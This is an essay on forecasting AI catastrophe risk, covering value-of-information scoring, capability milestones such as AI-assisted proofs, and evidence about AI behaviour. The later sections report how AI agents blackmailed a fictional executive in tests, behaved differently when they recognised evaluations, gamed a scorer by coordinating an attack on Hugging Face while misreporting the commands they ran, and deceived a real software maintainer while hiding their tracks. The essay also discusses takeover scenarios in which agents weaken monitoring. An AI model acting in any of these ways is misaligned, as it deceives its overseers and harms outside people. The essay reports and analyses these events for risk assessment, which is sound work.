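Group averages can be badly misleading too. On average, the experts gave a 37% chance that AI systems would shut people out of ordinary life, and their p(doom) would rise by a factor of 1.9 if that happened. Applying those figures to the group's average p(doom) of 17% gives a score of about 10% of the maximum, but the experts' individual scores averaged only 1.26%. One expert would have tripled his or her p(doom) but thought the event only 5% likely. Averaging the inputs first combines one person's large revision with another's high probability, which makes the question look far more informative than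 it is for the actual experts. The right procedure is to score the question for each person and then average the scores.

A VOI score also doesn't show the direction of the change. It is never negative, so an event that halves p(doom) can score as high as one that doubles it. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, a reader asked why the experts were so sure that a warning shot (a harmful incident short of catastrophe) would raise the risk, when it might also frighten governments into acting. FRI replied that only four to six experts had rated each question, and that people may not expect this particular kind of incident to provoke a useful response. In FRI's 2023 study, by contrast, the concerned group expected escalating, deadly incidents to lower their estimates. A list of indicators should therefore show the estimate after each answer alongside the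 score.

#### Overlapping questions

Two indicators that measure almost the same thing may both score well, but the second will add little once we know the first. FRI looked into this by asking the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four of the top questions. Seven superforecasters responded. Their average p(doom) would rise to 10.7 times its starting level if all four alarming events happened, and fall to about 0.3 times that level if none did.

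This exercise takes so much work that only the superforecasters did it, and nobody could do it for 20 indicators, which have over a million combinations. It is more practical to pick the indicator with the highest score, score the others again assuming its answer is known, and repeat.

By early 2024, the superforecasters' average p(doom) had risen from 0.25% to 0.94%, although none of the four questions had been settled. One superforecaster had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five hadn't moved. McCaslin and colleagues think that recent events or the effort of thinking through the scenarios might explain this. Either way, the reasons for the increases weren't on the list of indicators. A forecaster running a ten-year test should expect some changes like these, and should record the reason for every change she makes.

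#### What people say and what they do

Nobody has yet checked whether people revise their estimates as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest going back to the participants once the 2030 questions have answers and comparing their new estimates with the ones they predicted. That would test the method, and a ten-year test can include it with almost no extra work, because the forecaster will already have written down her conditional estimates. If she said a "yes" would raise her estimate from 10% to 20%, but it stays at 10% after a "yes", she has either learned something else in the meantime or misjudged what would change her mind.

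Even a perfect match would show only that she understands her own beliefs. VOI is calculated from her probabilities, so someone with a confident but mistaken theory of AI risk will give high scores to questions that have nothing to do with the real danger. VOI also doesn't measure what anybody could do with the answer. A yes to the study's top question would require more than a million deaths and a failed response, and by then much of the value of a warning would be gone. When two indicators have similar scores, the one that will be answered sooner is usually the better choice.

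### Cheaper searches

The method is laborious. It took 24 interviews, a team of question writers and several rounds of surveys, and the experts were much less willing to rate questions than to suggest them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend developing only one or two questions from each interview. They also put some of the best questions on public forecasting sites, including in a Metaculus series that lbiii announced in August 2024 in *Conditional Trees for AI Risk*. Public forecasts can make the estimated probability of each event more reliable. But VOI also needs an estimate of p(doom) given the event, and ideally both estimates should come from the same person.

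*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes a way to judge questions without waiting for the answers. Forecasters would predict how informative other skilled forecasters find a question, and earn rewards for accurate predictions. This could filter out idiosyncratic ratings like the 25%, but we couldn't tell from agreement alone whether that rating was a mistake or came from the one person who had noticed something important.

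Language models could take over some of the work. McCaslin and colleagues suggest using them to write and filter questions. *The near-term potential of AI forecasting* goes further and argues for public forecasting systems in which many AIs coordinate to produce the most useful information. It reports an experiment with "signs of life", which is encouraging but doesn't show that AI-written questions have a higher VOI. A model could easily suggest hundreds of indicators and point out the ones that overlap. It could also supply probabilities, but a ranking based on those would show what would change the model's estimate, not the forecaster's. The forecaster still has to provide the three numbers herself to find out what would change her own estimate. She can't safely copy the superforecasters' numbers either, because they gave most of them in 2023.

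## Deciding whether capability milestones should move the estimate

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The sceptics and concerned experts in FRI's 2023 study had already considered whether their p(doom) would change if AI solved a problem this famous. The proof is a capability milestone because it shows what AI systems can do, rather than what they tend to do or how society responds. Careful people disagree about whether such a milestone should raise p(doom), lower it or leave it unchanged.

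### A shorter time to prepare

AI can't overpower humanity until it is capable enough, so a milestone may bring one prerequisite of catastrophe closer. If it comes sooner than people expected, they also have less time to prepare. Members of LEAP, FRI's expert panel, made this argument in its ninth survey, in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists alike thought faster progress would raise the risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt. The median expert gave these probabilities of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years:

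| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

AI is a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario and can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one. The experts expected the pace of progress to matter much less for everyday harm than for catastrophe. Their median forecast of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 was $70 billion under rapid progress and $46 billion under slow, a ratio of about 1.5, compared with 5 for catastrophe by 2100.

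Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a one-in-five chance and, for simplicity, puts the risk at 2% on every other path. Her overall estimate for 2100 is 3.6% today, and learning that progress is rapid would nearly triple it, to 10%. Confirming the first two premises of Carlsmith's argument less than doubles his estimate, but that calculation keeps the probabilities of the later premises fixed. The LEAP experts thought rapid progress would make the later steps more dangerous too.

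This argument seems sound, but it applies to a whole scenario. A mathematical proof is weak evidence that AI will match the best humans at physical work by 2030, so it should move her estimate only a small part of the way from 3.6% to 10%.

### Milestones people already expected

Carlsmith thinks many people break the averaging rule by waiting for milestones they already expect, such as much better AI, before they start to worry.

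He criticizes his own 2021 estimate on these grounds. His estimate of 5% implied that it would rise to only about 8% once machines could outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion. On reflection, he expected to be much more worried than that. New language models had also alarmed him even though they were improving about as fast as he had predicted. He compares this to young men who enlist knowing that war is terrible and are still shocked by the trenches.

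A foreseeable milestone can still change the estimate. In an example Carlsmith takes from the researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so one mile ahead. You will probably pass that point without seeing a sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%. You can predict this rise, but you shouldn't start at 10%, because there is a 20% chance that a sign will cut your risk to zero.

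Continued progress in AI can raise the estimate as the missing sign does, because each year without a stall rules out some of the futures in which dangerous AI never arrives. The increase should be modest. A passenger who jumps from 8% to 50% when no sign appears has either learned something about the size of the waterfall or made a mistake earlier. If it was a mistake, Carlsmith advises admitting it and adopting the better number. Keeping a bad estimate low for consistency would make things worse.

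Carlsmith also considers whether to trust fear felt up close. A nervous flyer who knows she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane shouldn't raise her estimate now for that reason. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self about AI, because by then he will have seen much more of it. But he has to extend the same trust if he later looks at a powerful system and finds it less frightening than he expected.

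### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor would give most capability milestones little weight. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what a system can do from its power to change the world around it. A new method has to become a useful product, and organizations then have to rearrange their work around it. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to notice problems and keep control.

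The sceptics in the 2023 study held a similar view. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics' median probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, almost the same as the concerned group's 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics mentioned slow progress in robotics and a long tail of important tasks that would still need people. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

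For people with this view, even very impressive cognitive milestones are consistent with centuries of human control. The view is coherent, but it relies on slow diffusion to protect us, and a developer can use its own powerful system before anyone else adopts it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, the company ran roughly 10,000 AI agents for about 88 hours on an unreleased system.

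Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that these agents had only the computing power OpenAI gave them, and used it to study fluids. This suggests that a forecaster who shares their view should track what developers allow their internal systems to control, because that could change quickly even if public adoption is slow.

### Strong systems that do no harm

Some people find it reassuring when a very capable system causes no disaster. Participants in the 2023 study said how their p(doom) would change if world output in some year before 2070 exceeded its previous peak by more than 15%. Many of them took such growth as a sign of extremely capable AI. Ten of the 22 would raise their estimates, eight would lower them and four wouldn't change them. Surprisingly, six of the eight belonged to the concerned group.

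One of the six reasoned that such growth would mean that AI more capable than humans existed and had not killed everyone that year, and would lower their estimate to about 25%. Other participants thought that AI useful enough to produce this growth would be a sign of dangerous AI to come.

The participant who would come down to 25% was combining two observations, that powerful AI had arrived and that a year had then passed without a catastrophe. Arrival might raise someone's estimate while the safe year lowers it, so it is better to record them separately. The safe year also counts as exposure only if the systems had opportunities to do serious damage, and a model that works on prime numbers under a mathematician's direction has few.

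### Putting the disagreement into numbers

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. She gives a milestone a 90% chance of arriving by 2030 if that catastrophe will happen and a 60% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the milestone's arrival by 2030 raises her odds from 1:9 to 1.5:9, a probability of 14.3%.

If she instead gives the milestone a 95% chance in the dangerous world and 90% in the safe one, the ratio is only about 1.06. Its arrival raises her estimate only to 10.5%, because almost everyone expected it. She would learn more if it failed to arrive, since her estimate would fall to 2.7% with the first pair of numbers and 5.3% with the second.

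These calculations treat an arrival in 2024 and an arrival in 2029 as the same event. That is a mistake if the danger comes partly from having too little time. She can fix it by dividing the 95% and the 90% between an early and a late period:

| When the milestone arrives | Chance in the dangerous world | Chance in the safe world | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2026 | 45% | 30% | 14.3% |
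| From 2027 to 2030 | 50% | 60% | 8.5% |
| Not by 2030 | 5% | 10% | 5.3% |

The milestone is still almost certain to arrive by 2030, but she can now learn something from the date. If it arrives in 2028, her estimate should *fall* slightly, because the early arrival she associated with danger didn't happen. She could foresee the milestone but not its date, so Carlsmith can be right that people should already have taken a milestone into account, and the LEAP experts can also be right that fast progress is bad news.

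Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the danger depends on things other than the date of a proof would put nearly equal numbers in the two middle columns. Any reassurance would come from a separate update on what happens after the milestone. Suppose the milestone arrives early and two quiet years follow. If she thinks those quiet years are 90% as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one, her estimate falls from 14.3% to 13.0%.

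She has to fill in the table before the milestone arrives. Anyone who fills it in for the Riemann hypothesis now will struggle to remember how unlikely a proof by 2026 seemed in 2023.

### The 2023 cruxes in December 2026

Participants in FRI's 2023 study considered 37 possible cruxes, or questions whose answers might change their estimates. Four are often treated as capability milestones, and checking AI against their exact wording shows how far it has come on each.

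| Crux, with a deadline of 2030 | What has to happen | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novel mathematics | AI is responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem | Very probably met |
| AI coding | AI can reliably write bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines | Open to dispute |
| AI writing AI | Without being asked, an AI writes AI software that is better at writing AI software, and deploys it without permission | No known public case |
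| Autonomous replication | METR or a similar project concludes that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation | No known public finding |

#### Mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis is a Millennium Prize problem and part of a Hilbert problem, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes. Alpöge released his proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it.

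A computer-checked proof may prove a slightly different theorem from the one people have in mind. The volunteers therefore used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code themselves, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. It is almost certainly correct, although no human fully understands it yet.

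The remaining issue is whether AI was "responsible" for the proof. FRI's question counts AI as responsible if researchers at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, judge that people identified the key pieces of the solution using prompts to an AI system. Alpöge has said that he directed the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. In a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He works for Anthropic, which benefits from this account, but he is also giving away credit for the most famous proof of his life, so it would be strange to disbelieve him. The Open Philanthropy researchers don't seem to have ruled publicly, but "yes" is by far the most likely answer.

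The main uncertainty about the Navier–Stokes problem is whether the proof is correct. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to an internal AI system, so AI's responsibility would be hard to deny. But in the days after the announcement, International Business Times reported that nobody had independently verified the proof. Other researchers announced AI-assisted work on a Navier–Stokes problem on the same day as the Riemann proof, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had checked it. The crux needs only one solved problem, so the Riemann hypothesis is enough.

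The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each Millennium problem, hasn't decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. Its president told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era". If FRI had asked whether AI would *win* a Millennium Prize, the question might have stayed open for years after AI became able to solve one of the problems.

#### Coding

The same proof makes the coding crux hard to judge. Alpöge's library is 1,700 times longer than the 10,000 lines in the question, and the checkers found no errors in it. But Lean rejects any invalid step, so a model writing a proof gets immediate feedback on its mistakes. Ordinary software has no equivalent check, and it can run without errors while doing something its users never wanted. One success also can't show that AI writes long programs *reliably*, since we don't know how many attempts failed.

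METR's measurements are closer to everyday programming. It estimates a model's 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes four times out of five. In May 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Writing and debugging 10,000 lines takes a person far longer than that, and most people wouldn't call succeeding four times out of five "reliably" doing something. A strict judge would probably say that AI has not met this crux yet, though a lenient one could cite the proof as evidence that it has.

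#### AI that acts without permission

The crux about AI writing AI is whether an AI will help build a better model unasked and deploy it without permission. This requires much more than capability, since a model could have the necessary ability for years and never do either. Companies already use their models to help build better ones, but they ask the models to do it.

The replication crux also mixes different kinds of evidence. A model needs only to produce detailed, workable plans for copying itself, but it must actually be good at acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Evaluators can demonstrate those two abilities in the real world or in close simulations, and they set their own standard for what counts as effective.

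RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, broke replication into smaller tasks. The best models at the time could rent cloud computers and copy model files out of lightly protected systems, but they had trouble passing identity checks and keeping their copies running. Those failures are poor evidence about today's models, which are much stronger. They might already meet the conditions, but the crux would still count as unmet if no evaluator had tested them and reported the result, so an unmet crux is reassuring only if evaluators have run the tests.

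### No alarm that everyone hears

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky predicted that no milestone would make people agree that dangerous AI was close. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where people were filling in forms. Three quarters of those alone reported the smoke, but only a tenth of those sitting with two actors who ignored it did. A fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, which makes it socially acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky expected AI achievements to be more like the smoke, with each person seeing others stay calm.

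The Riemann proof doesn't seem to have served as an alarm. According to International Business Times, mathematicians discussed how excited to be and whether a proof nobody fully understands is satisfying. But this was an easy test for Yudkowsky's prediction to pass, because in 2023 the median sceptic had already given the questions on mathematics and coding a value of information of zero.

That could be complacency, but the sceptics also had a reason. They mostly doubt that AI will seek power and succeed in taking it, and proving a theorem involves neither. Many said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and the replication crux was one of the few that mattered to both groups. Yudkowsky may be right that no milestone will alarm everyone at once, but two people can still agree on one if they choose it from the steps they dispute.

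### Measures that have run out of room

A measure stops being useful once the best models reach the top of its range. METR's time horizon is close to that point. METR warns on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The early Mythos model reached at least 16 hours at the easier standard of 50% success. METR's tests can therefore show that a newer model is above this level, but not by how much.

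This could affect a forecast from the LEAP panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that this horizon was doubling about every 4.2 months. If the horizon kept growing at that rate from 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, it would pass eight hours before the end of 2026. But a model with an eight-hour horizon at 80% success would probably have a 50% horizon well beyond 16 hours, where METR doesn't trust its own figures. Models might therefore reach the milestone without anyone being able to confirm the date.

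Famous unsolved problems have a similar drawback, because the mathematics crux can be met only once and further solutions will add little to what the first one showed. A forecaster covering ten years should choose a harder replacement for each measure at the start, along with a rule for when to switch. If she picks the replacement later, she may be tempted to choose one that current models happen to fail.

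### What forecasters did when capability beat their expectations

AI has repeatedly outperformed the LEAP experts' forecasts. In late 2025 their median forecast for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was only five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together solved three. The score therefore exaggerates the improvement, but the experts had still expected reaching 33% to take five years.

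Something similar happened with METR's horizon. The median expert in the eighth survey expected the 80% figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April and had passed three hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

#### They expected more impact

The eighth survey repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040. Respondents answered on the Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

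These are small changes. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, and 11% lowered it by more than that. Also, the scale measures importance, which includes benefits, so someone can decide that AI will matter more than electricity without becoming more afraid of it. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

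The eighth survey also shows that the experts had built little of this into their timelines. They thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive before 2100 and, if it did, gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. That implies roughly a 20% chance by 2039, and less by the end of a ten-year window in October 2036. AGI within the decade would therefore surprise the typical LEAP expert, so Carlsmith's point that the estimate already included the news wouldn't apply.

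#### Did they expect more risk?

The ninth survey is harder to interpret because FRI published no earlier risk forecast from the same panel. The closest comparison is FRI's 2022 tournament, which used the same threshold of more than 10% of humanity dying within five years.

| Forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Group | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI experts | 12% |
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | 2.1% |
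| LEAP, 2026, slow progress | Experts | 2% |
| LEAP, 2026, rapid progress | Experts | 10% |

If we assume the risk under moderate progress falls between the two LEAP figures, the typical LEAP expert's overall estimate must be below 10%. That is lower than the tournament experts' 12%, even though AI advanced much faster in the meantime than most forecasters had predicted.

Many of the tournament's AI experts came from the community that works on existential risk, while LEAP also includes industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. This difference could easily hide a rise in everyone's estimates, so the comparison doesn't show that experts have become less worried. Still, it means LEAP can't be used as evidence that unexpected progress has raised risk estimates.

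LEAP experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public 35%. Most of these forecasters expect serious AI accidents or attacks, but expect them to stop far short of a global catastrophe. Some thought smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules in time.

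#### People who were asked twice

The 2023 study followed the same individuals, though only for eight weeks, starting in April, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them attributed this to growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after GPT-4. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely.

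In this case, an impressive new model seems to have lowered some people's p(doom) by frightening others into action. The concerned participants hadn't foreseen this. When FRI asked them how particular policies would affect their estimates, they often said the effect would be small. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this looks inconsistent with what those participants later did. This is a reason not to rely too much on anyone's account of what would change their mind, including one's own.

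Two rises in risk estimates are weak evidence to the contrary. Two people accounted for the whole increase among the superforecasters in FRI's conditional trees project. The median estimate doubled in the AI Impacts surveys, but that may reflect a change in who replied. Neither study can separate the effect of new capabilities from everything else that happened in those years.

So there is good evidence that capability beat expectations, some evidence that forecasters then expected AI to matter more, and no clear evidence that their risk estimates rose as a result. FRI could test this directly by asking the same people the ninth survey's question again. The experts' earlier answers imply that if AI matches the best humans at cognitive and physical work by 2030, their median estimate of catastrophe by 2100 should then be close to 10%. If it is still around 3%, they should be able to say what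 they learned in the meantime that reassured them.

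## Reading AI behaviour, accidents and society's response

Knowing for certain what AI can do would leave most of Carlsmith's argument unsettled, because it also depends on whether capable systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and whether people stop them. Many of the sceptics in the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues had said that real demonstrations would shift their views, and by late 2026 there were several. Some were laboratory tests, and two were incidents in July 2026 in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) acted against real organizations and people.

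### What laboratory tests can show

Researchers usually test for dangerous tendencies by inventing a situation in which misbehaviour would help the model. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), each model handled email for a fictional company and learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

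These rates are alarming, but the researchers had deliberately closed off most of the harmless ways for the model to protect its position. The 96% is the blackmail rate under those conditions, and we can't infer from it how often the same model would blackmail anyone in a real office.

Participants in the 2023 study foresaw this difficulty. They estimated the probability that, by 2030, at least four peer-reviewed papers would show models in different fields pursuing subgoals that help with almost any aim, such as gaining resources. The concerned group's median was 65% and the sceptics' was 14%, yet the question's median value of information was zero in both groups. One participant thought such behaviour was "not very difficult to demonstrate". If determined researchers would find such behaviour whether or not AI is dangerous, finding it has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

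Other tests suggest that developers can fix some failures. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They measured how often the models acted covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other.

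In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that had become broadly malicious after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code. Training them on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. The result is more hopeful than most pessimists would have predicted, but the researchers had caused the fault themselves and knew what to look for, whereas a developer would first have to notice the fault before training it away.

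After the training, the models took fewer covert actions, but they also reasoned more often that they were being tested. Schoen and colleagues found that this reasoning itself made covert actions less common, so some of the improvement may disappear in situations that don't look like tests.

### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, was already common in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Across random pairs of one test transcript and one real transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people.

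Awareness of being tested is also associated with different behaviour. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. The runs were not randomly assigned to these two groups, so something else may explain part of the difference. Still, a safety test could miss most of the harmful behaviour if the model identifies it as a test.

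In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a new model has some dangerous tendency. A model with the tendency misbehaves 80% of the time in a realistic test that it doesn't recognize, and a model without the tendency misbehaves 5% of the time. In the second column of the table, a dangerous model recognizes the test 80% of the time and then behaves perfectly. In the third column, the test is instead so contrived that even a safe model misbehaves 60% of the time.

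| Result of one test | Realistic and unrecognized | Often recognized | Contrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misbehaves | 91% | 68% | 47% |
| The model behaves well | 12% | 37% | 25% |

Failing a test is less informative mainly when the scenario is contrived, and passing is less informative mainly when the model knows it is being tested. When models often recognize the test, a failure still raises the estimate from 40% to 68%, while a pass lowers it by only three points. Repeating the test a thousand times wouldn't help much, because a model that recognizes it once will probably recognize it again.

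Researchers can reduce the first doubt by removing the pressure and seeing whether the behaviour remains. They can give the model a task it can solve honestly, tell it plainly what is forbidden, or look for the behaviour in ordinary work that wasn't designed as a test. One sceptic in the 2023 study made a similar distinction. He gave a 15% chance that by 2030 evaluators would find models able to copy themselves and evade shutdown, but said his estimate would be "far, far lower" for a model doing so unprompted in the real world.

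Testers need different methods to address the second doubt. They can build tests from records of real use, compare runs in which the model does and doesn't mention being tested, or intervene inside the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that suppressing the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness made some misbehaviour more common. Monitoring real use is better still, provided the model can't alter the records.

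### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a target program and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they organized a joint attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how this happened.

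Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of each other in a shared software service, and turned that service into a message board. In less than a week, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. One agent coordinated much of the cheating and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

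The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to get the answers. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answer to any task, but they expected the scorer to check their records and reject answers obtained improperly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could have cheated successfully with what they already had.

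Two other findings make the incident more serious. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, although nobody has reported that they were deliberately trained as a team. In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases METR found were small trials that a reader could spot easily.

The artificial setup explains part of this, since the agents were taking a hacking test and many had tasks that nobody could complete. But nobody had set Hugging Face up as a target, and agents joined the attack after recognizing that it was outside their task. At least one agent judged the plan malicious and refused. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, asked for that agent's name so that people could honour it.

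The agents knew they were being tested and had read the paper describing the test. They still behaved badly, because they were trying to satisfy the scorer rather than the people who had set it up. A model that recognizes a test will look good only in the respects it expects the tester to check.

METR looked only at agents that had used the message board, and most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never did, so 700 out of 1,200 is not the rate at which such agents attack companies. Dividing 700 by the total number launched would not give that rate either, because many of the other agents may have had solvable tasks or never come across the board.

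The investigation also had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, which led to errors that took time to catch. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The agreed scope also excluded what are probably the three most important questions for someone trying to revise p(doom): whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

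### The UK's July runs

Two weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents it was testing had also acted against real people. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran seven models on two simulated computer networks, 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
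|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI adds that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on an alert human.

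The conditions were permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so an impossible task can't be the whole explanation.

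The runs in the table were not independent, because one agent left public messages and working accounts for others, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions also came from a single sustained effort by one agent. The table therefore does not show that Mythos 5 misbehaves 21% of the time.

AISI can't tell how far the agent understood that its targets were real. This is the opposite of the doubt about the blackmail experiment. Here the agent may have believed it was in a fictional exercise and done things it would refuse to do to real people. That would make the behaviour less sinister but not much safer, because the maintainer was a real person.

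A simulated follow-up avoids some of these problems, because testers can repeat it without endangering anybody. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, again without its cyber filters, carried out an attack of this kind, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the stronger one behaved worse, and someone confident in current alignment methods should have expected the opposite.

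### How much the incidents should count

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls it "genie behavior" when agents take unsanctioned action to achieve what someone asked for. A commenter on Ajeya Cotra's account of the Hugging Face attack similarly suggests that the agents were trying very hard to finish their tasks and weren't "rogue" at all.

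This may be the right description, but it is only partly reassuring. Carlsmith fears that AIs will seek power as a means to some other aim, and breaking into a company to pass a test is a small example of that. We should be more reassured by how limited the aims were, since an agent that wants a passing score has no use for permanent control of anything.

Cotra, one of METR's three investigators, draws a much more pessimistic conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she gives her personal view that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Earlier cases involved single agents editing a test or peeking at an answer file, while this one involved over a thousand agents on projects that outlasted individual agents. She thinks another jump that size could result in agents maintaining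 a hidden presence inside an AI company, and that leading agents will likely be able to do so within six months. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring as the company handed them more work.

"More than 50% of the way" describes progress, not a probability, and nobody knows how long the rest of the way is. One commenter listed seven possible routes to a takeover, from a robot coup to nuclear threats, and doubted that most would be available in six months. Another replied that Cotra had meant only the first step, the hidden presence. Her forecast dates this step to around the end of February 2027, but it concerns what agents *could* do, and a successful hidden presence would by definition be hard to find. Controlled tests by outsiders would be the best way to check the forecast.

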